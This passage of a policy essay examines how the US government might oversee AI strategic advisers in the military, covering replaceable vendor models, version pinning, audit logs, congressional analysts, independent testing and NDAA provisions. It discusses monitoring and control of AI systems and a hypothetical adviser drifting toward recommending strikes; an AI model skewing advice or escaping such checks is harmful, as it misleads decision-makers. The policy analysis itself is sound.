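4. A review layer applies the state's own rules and sends difficult cases to people.
5. An authorisation layer blocks any important action that a designated person has not approved.
6. An audit layer records the model, version, prompts, human changes and outcome.

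The common format makes models replaceable, because the rest of the system works the same way whichever company supplied the answer. The state can also keep a version until it chooses to change it, which is called "pinning", and roll back to an earlier one. If an update made an adviser much more likely to recommend blockades, the staff could compare both versions' answers to the same question and return to the old version. Wei and Shu suggest testing any system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

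In the earlier invented example of switching costs, moving to a competitor cost the department 25 and it planned two years ahead, so it would accept vendor conditions costing up to 12.5 a year. If a replaceable design cut the cost of moving to 8, the department would accept only up to 4 a year. If the vendor pushed its conditions to the limit in each case, the design would be worth having if it cost less than 8.5 a year to maintain.

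Wei and Shu acknowledge that they offer an argument and no experiments. They also keep the workings of their own method secret, although their paper is about the dangers of depending on systems one cannot inspect. Their design would do more about contract terms than about how a model frames options. Its logs could show that a model had proposed three naval plans, but somebody would still have to notice that a diplomatic one was missing.

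The larger problem is that Wei and Shu treat the state as a single user. Somebody has to run the state-owned layer, set the thresholds for warnings and choose which model answers the president's questions. The power the vendor loses goes to the generals if officers do this work, and to the president if White House aides do it.

A government could go further and own its models. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is 230 times the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement. The comparison is loose because the infrastructure could also run commercial models. A government model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, and commanders might not want it.

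Contracts with several vendors cost less. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) argued that the Pentagon should avoid terms that make it difficult or expensive to switch vendors. Parts of a bill by Warren and Senator Eric Schmitt are now in the Senate's version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The provision would require competition for AI and cloud contracts and give priority to technology that works with several vendors, according to her office's *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA*. The previous year's act included optional model contract terms for intelligence agencies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

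Every extra vendor also brings another model to test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that AI systems meet standards, such as for oversight and explainability, before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard "model card" would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. This would help buyers before they depend on a model, but the card would not include a leaning that nobody had tested for.

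### Getting the general's view to the president

A president with a fast and fluent AI adviser might stop asking his generals for advice. The simplest remedy would extend the existing rule that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must relay the other chiefs' dissents. Congress could require that any AI assessment of a military option reach the president with the chairman's written view and any dissents from that view attached. The chairman would have to write his view before seeing the AI's assessment, because otherwise it would be less independent and lose much of its value.

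The main drawback is delay. An AI can assess three plans in a few minutes, while the chairman's staff may need a day, and a president in a crisis will not want to wait. Congress could allow an exception for emergencies, but it would cover many of the most important decisions.

The Senate's 2027 bill already contains a narrower rule of this kind. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would forbid cuts to American forces in Europe or Korea until the defense secretary certifies that the cuts are in the national interest. It would also direct the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commanders concerned to assess the risks independently. This rule has some force because it can block the cuts, but it would be much harder to make a president wait for a document before responding to an attack.

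A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require the military to keep detailed records of how it made decisions and selected targets, and would protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds similar requirements in bills by Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, but little guidance on which records the military must keep so that someone can later reconstruct a decision.

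A useful record of strategic advice would include the question, the standing instructions, the model's version, the data, every answer and the parts of those answers that someone passed on. An inspector could then catch a general who ran a model twenty times and showed the president only one result, or an aide who did the same to make the general look foolish.

People are also more guarded when they know they are on the record. An aide may ask the model safer questions, or call a friend instead. A chairman may write an equivocal memorandum like the one General Cogny sent before Dien Bien Phu. Congress could seal the records for ten years to encourage candour, but by then the president would have left office and they would mainly interest historians.

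A law can put written advice in front of a leader, but it can't make him listen. President Johnson had years of reports that the bombing of North Vietnam was not working, and he trusted his instincts instead. Congress probably can't dictate whom a commander-in-chief consults, either. But a law can make it politically riskier to ignore advice. In the survey experiments, military opposition reduced public support for presidents by 7 or 8 points. A president who expects the chairman's written objection to become public has a good reason to read it first, if only to prepare an answer.

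Officers also have to be willing to object. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House and Senate bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon after a year of disputes, including firings that some lawmakers see as politically motivated. The Senate bill would let the defense secretary delay an officer's promotion for 30 days, but the secretary would then have to justify the delay to Congress in writing.

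An example with invented numbers shows why this could affect advice. Suppose a general thinks that objecting has a one-in-ten chance of changing a decision and a one-in-five chance of ending his career. He counts changing the decision as a gain of 40 and the end of his career as a loss of 30. His expected gain from objecting is 4 and his expected loss is 6, so he keeps quiet. If having to explain punishments to Congress halves the risk to his career, his expected loss falls to 3, and he speaks up. But the Senate's rule covers promotions, and the generals who advise presidents have few promotions left to lose, while the president could still replace the chairman.

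### Analysts for civilians and for Congress

If only the armed forces had good AI analysis, civilians could get their own models and technical staff. The defense secretary's civilian aides or the National Security Council would run one adviser, with instructions that officers had not written. Congress could have another, perhaps at the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for it. When the Pentagon sent Congress a plan, committee staff could use their own model to look for missing options and identify the assumptions that mattered most.

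Congress has taken only small steps towards building its own AI expertise. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out why. This is quick and free, but many of those contacts will work for the vendors or agencies involved.

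Congress would have to pay for something more permanent, and it could easily afford to. Thirty analysts at $300,000 each would cost $9 million a year, less than a thousandth of one percent of the Senate's $1.1 trillion defence spending bill. Clearances and secure computers would be harder to get. Kane and Chaudhry report that a security clearance takes most of a year and that the Pentagon needs more than two years to accredit some of its classified computing facilities. A president who started from nothing on his first day could be halfway through his term before his analysts could use a secret file. The analysts would then need the military's data, which Congress would probably have to require the Pentagon to share.

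Rival analyses would do more to improve the debate if each side had to disclose its assumptions as well as its conclusions. Suppose the Pentagon's model predicts that four ships would be lost reopening a strait, and Congress's model predicts nine. If they publish only their totals, each side will quote its own. If they also exchange assumptions, as McNamara's analysts did at their best, they may find that one model assumed 200 mines and the other 500. An intelligence officer can then help them judge which number is more realistic.

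Political pressure would favour publishing only totals. The House and Senate armed services committees each have majority and minority members, so Congress might end up with four teams of analysts. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) warns that a military AI might give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about an enemy, and the same could happen to congressional staff with a view about the president. Requiring each side to run the other's assumptions through its own model and show the results would help, though anyone could still quote only the most convenient run on television.

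### The authorisation acts for 2026 and 2027

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the AI provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Two of them could affect advice. One, Section 1533, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard way of assessing its AI models, and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028, two years after the act became law. If vendors release a new model every three months, eight will have come out by then.

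Section 1533 also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems could therefore escape assessment. A strategic adviser could be one of them, because one that serves the defense secretary, the chairman and their closest aides might have 40 users. The department's rules would be even less likely to cover an adviser in the White House.

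Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A civilian and an officer would therefore write policy together, including policy on how to keep humans making decisions. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee existed. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

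The 2027 defence authorization act is not yet law. The full House had passed its version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with a Senate committee's text. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

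| Provision | What it would do | Why it may miss strategic advice |
|---|---|---|
| **2026 act, section 1533** | Assess major AI systems by January 2028 | Leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users |
| **2026 act, section 1535** | Set up a joint committee on advanced AI | No staff or budget of its own |
| **2027 House bill, section 1524** | Update policy on AI that influences decisions on force, including audits | Binds the Pentagon, not the White House |
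| **2027 Senate bill, section 1647** | Require human responsibility, testing and records of target selection | Written for weapons and targeting |

The House provision, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, comes closest to covering an AI strategic adviser. It applies to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, and it specifically mentions operational planning. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) had asked for roughly this scope in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, arguing that oversight should reach systems that shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. A general's planning tool would clearly fall under the House's wording, but advice on whether to go to war might not count as "operational".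 The Pentagon would have a year to write the policy and would then report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032.

The Senate's bill would set stricter rules for weapons. It would also require training in how to question or override an AI's output, and a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills. People who defend the role of officers' judgment would probably welcome both the training and the study.

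### Oversight after the barriers came down

Rules in an authorisation act matter more now because the Pentagon has been removing its own. Its January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement on testing, contracting or hiring that is not in a statute. Kane and Chaudhry think many of these barriers were worth removing, but object that the department has not built the capacity to judge the AI it can now adopt so quickly.

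In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half, allowing seven days for the cuts. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the administration wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, although the Senate's bill would make it responsible for testing military AI. The office that handles responsible AI began writing clearer test procedures in the spring and then lost staff too. Kane and Chaudhry also found that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for three bodies provided for in the 2026 act, including the assessment team.

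As a result, the department relies heavily on vendors' own tests. In the latest public comparison, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Nobody outside the programme can say how it compares now. If the Pentagon cannot check whether a system recognises a tank, it is unlikely to notice that an AI adviser has begun to recommend air strikes slightly too often.

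Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. Some of the work would be done outside the Pentagon, and the results would have to be reported. They suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Both get much of their money from the Pentagon, so Congress would need to fund the tests separately if it wanted findings the Pentagon might not welcome. The proposal is mainly about targeting, where testers can compare a machine with human analysts. Testing strategic advice would be harder, but these centres could at least run each new version of an adviser through the same invented crises and report what had changed.

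### Where the proposals conflict

Controlling which version of a model is in use is hard to combine with adopting new models quickly. Under the House committee's text, the goal is to put new models on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release while also keeping a registry of versions. A headquarters that stays with a version it has tested will soon be using an old model, but if it always switches to the newest, it will seldom know the model well.

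Replaceable models could also undermine independent advice. If the Pentagon built one state-owned layer for everyone, the president's aides and the general's planners could choose different models and still get their data, instructions and warning thresholds from the same office. Separate layers would avoid this, but the government would have to pay for the work twice.

The sharpest conflict is over limits on leaders. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict what it may do with their technology. Kane and Chaudhry are uneasy about companies setting such limits, but they point out that the department now has a reason to prefer vendors with fewer limits while it cannot verify what any of them deliver. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from punishing AI companies over such disputes (Axios, *Dems tee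 up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026), but it failed in committee (Briefly, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*).

Wei and Shu's design would go further than the memorandum by giving the state control over when a model refuses. Anthropic's prohibitions on two uses would become settings that a defense secretary could change. This would protect elected leaders from a company's veto, but it would also remove one of the few limits on their power that they did not set themselves.

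Congress could replace the vendors' limits with its own. Just Security reports that the Senate's bill would prohibit, with no waiver, certain domestic surveillance and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. These prohibitions are close to Anthropic's two limits, but elected lawmakers would have written them, and they would apply whichever company supplied the model. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would similarly bar spending on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. For people who think voters' representatives should set such limits, this is clearly better than leaving them to a company. Enforcement would still depend on someone discovering violations inside a classified system, and the Arms Control Association notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined.

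Neither limit would apply to strategic advice. Suppose a president is tired of warnings about escalation and tells his staff to show them only when the risk reaches 40 percent, instead of 10 percent. Under a fully sovereign design, no vendor could object, and no surveillance or weapons law would forbid the change. A general would learn of it only if the staff told him or a law let him read the log.
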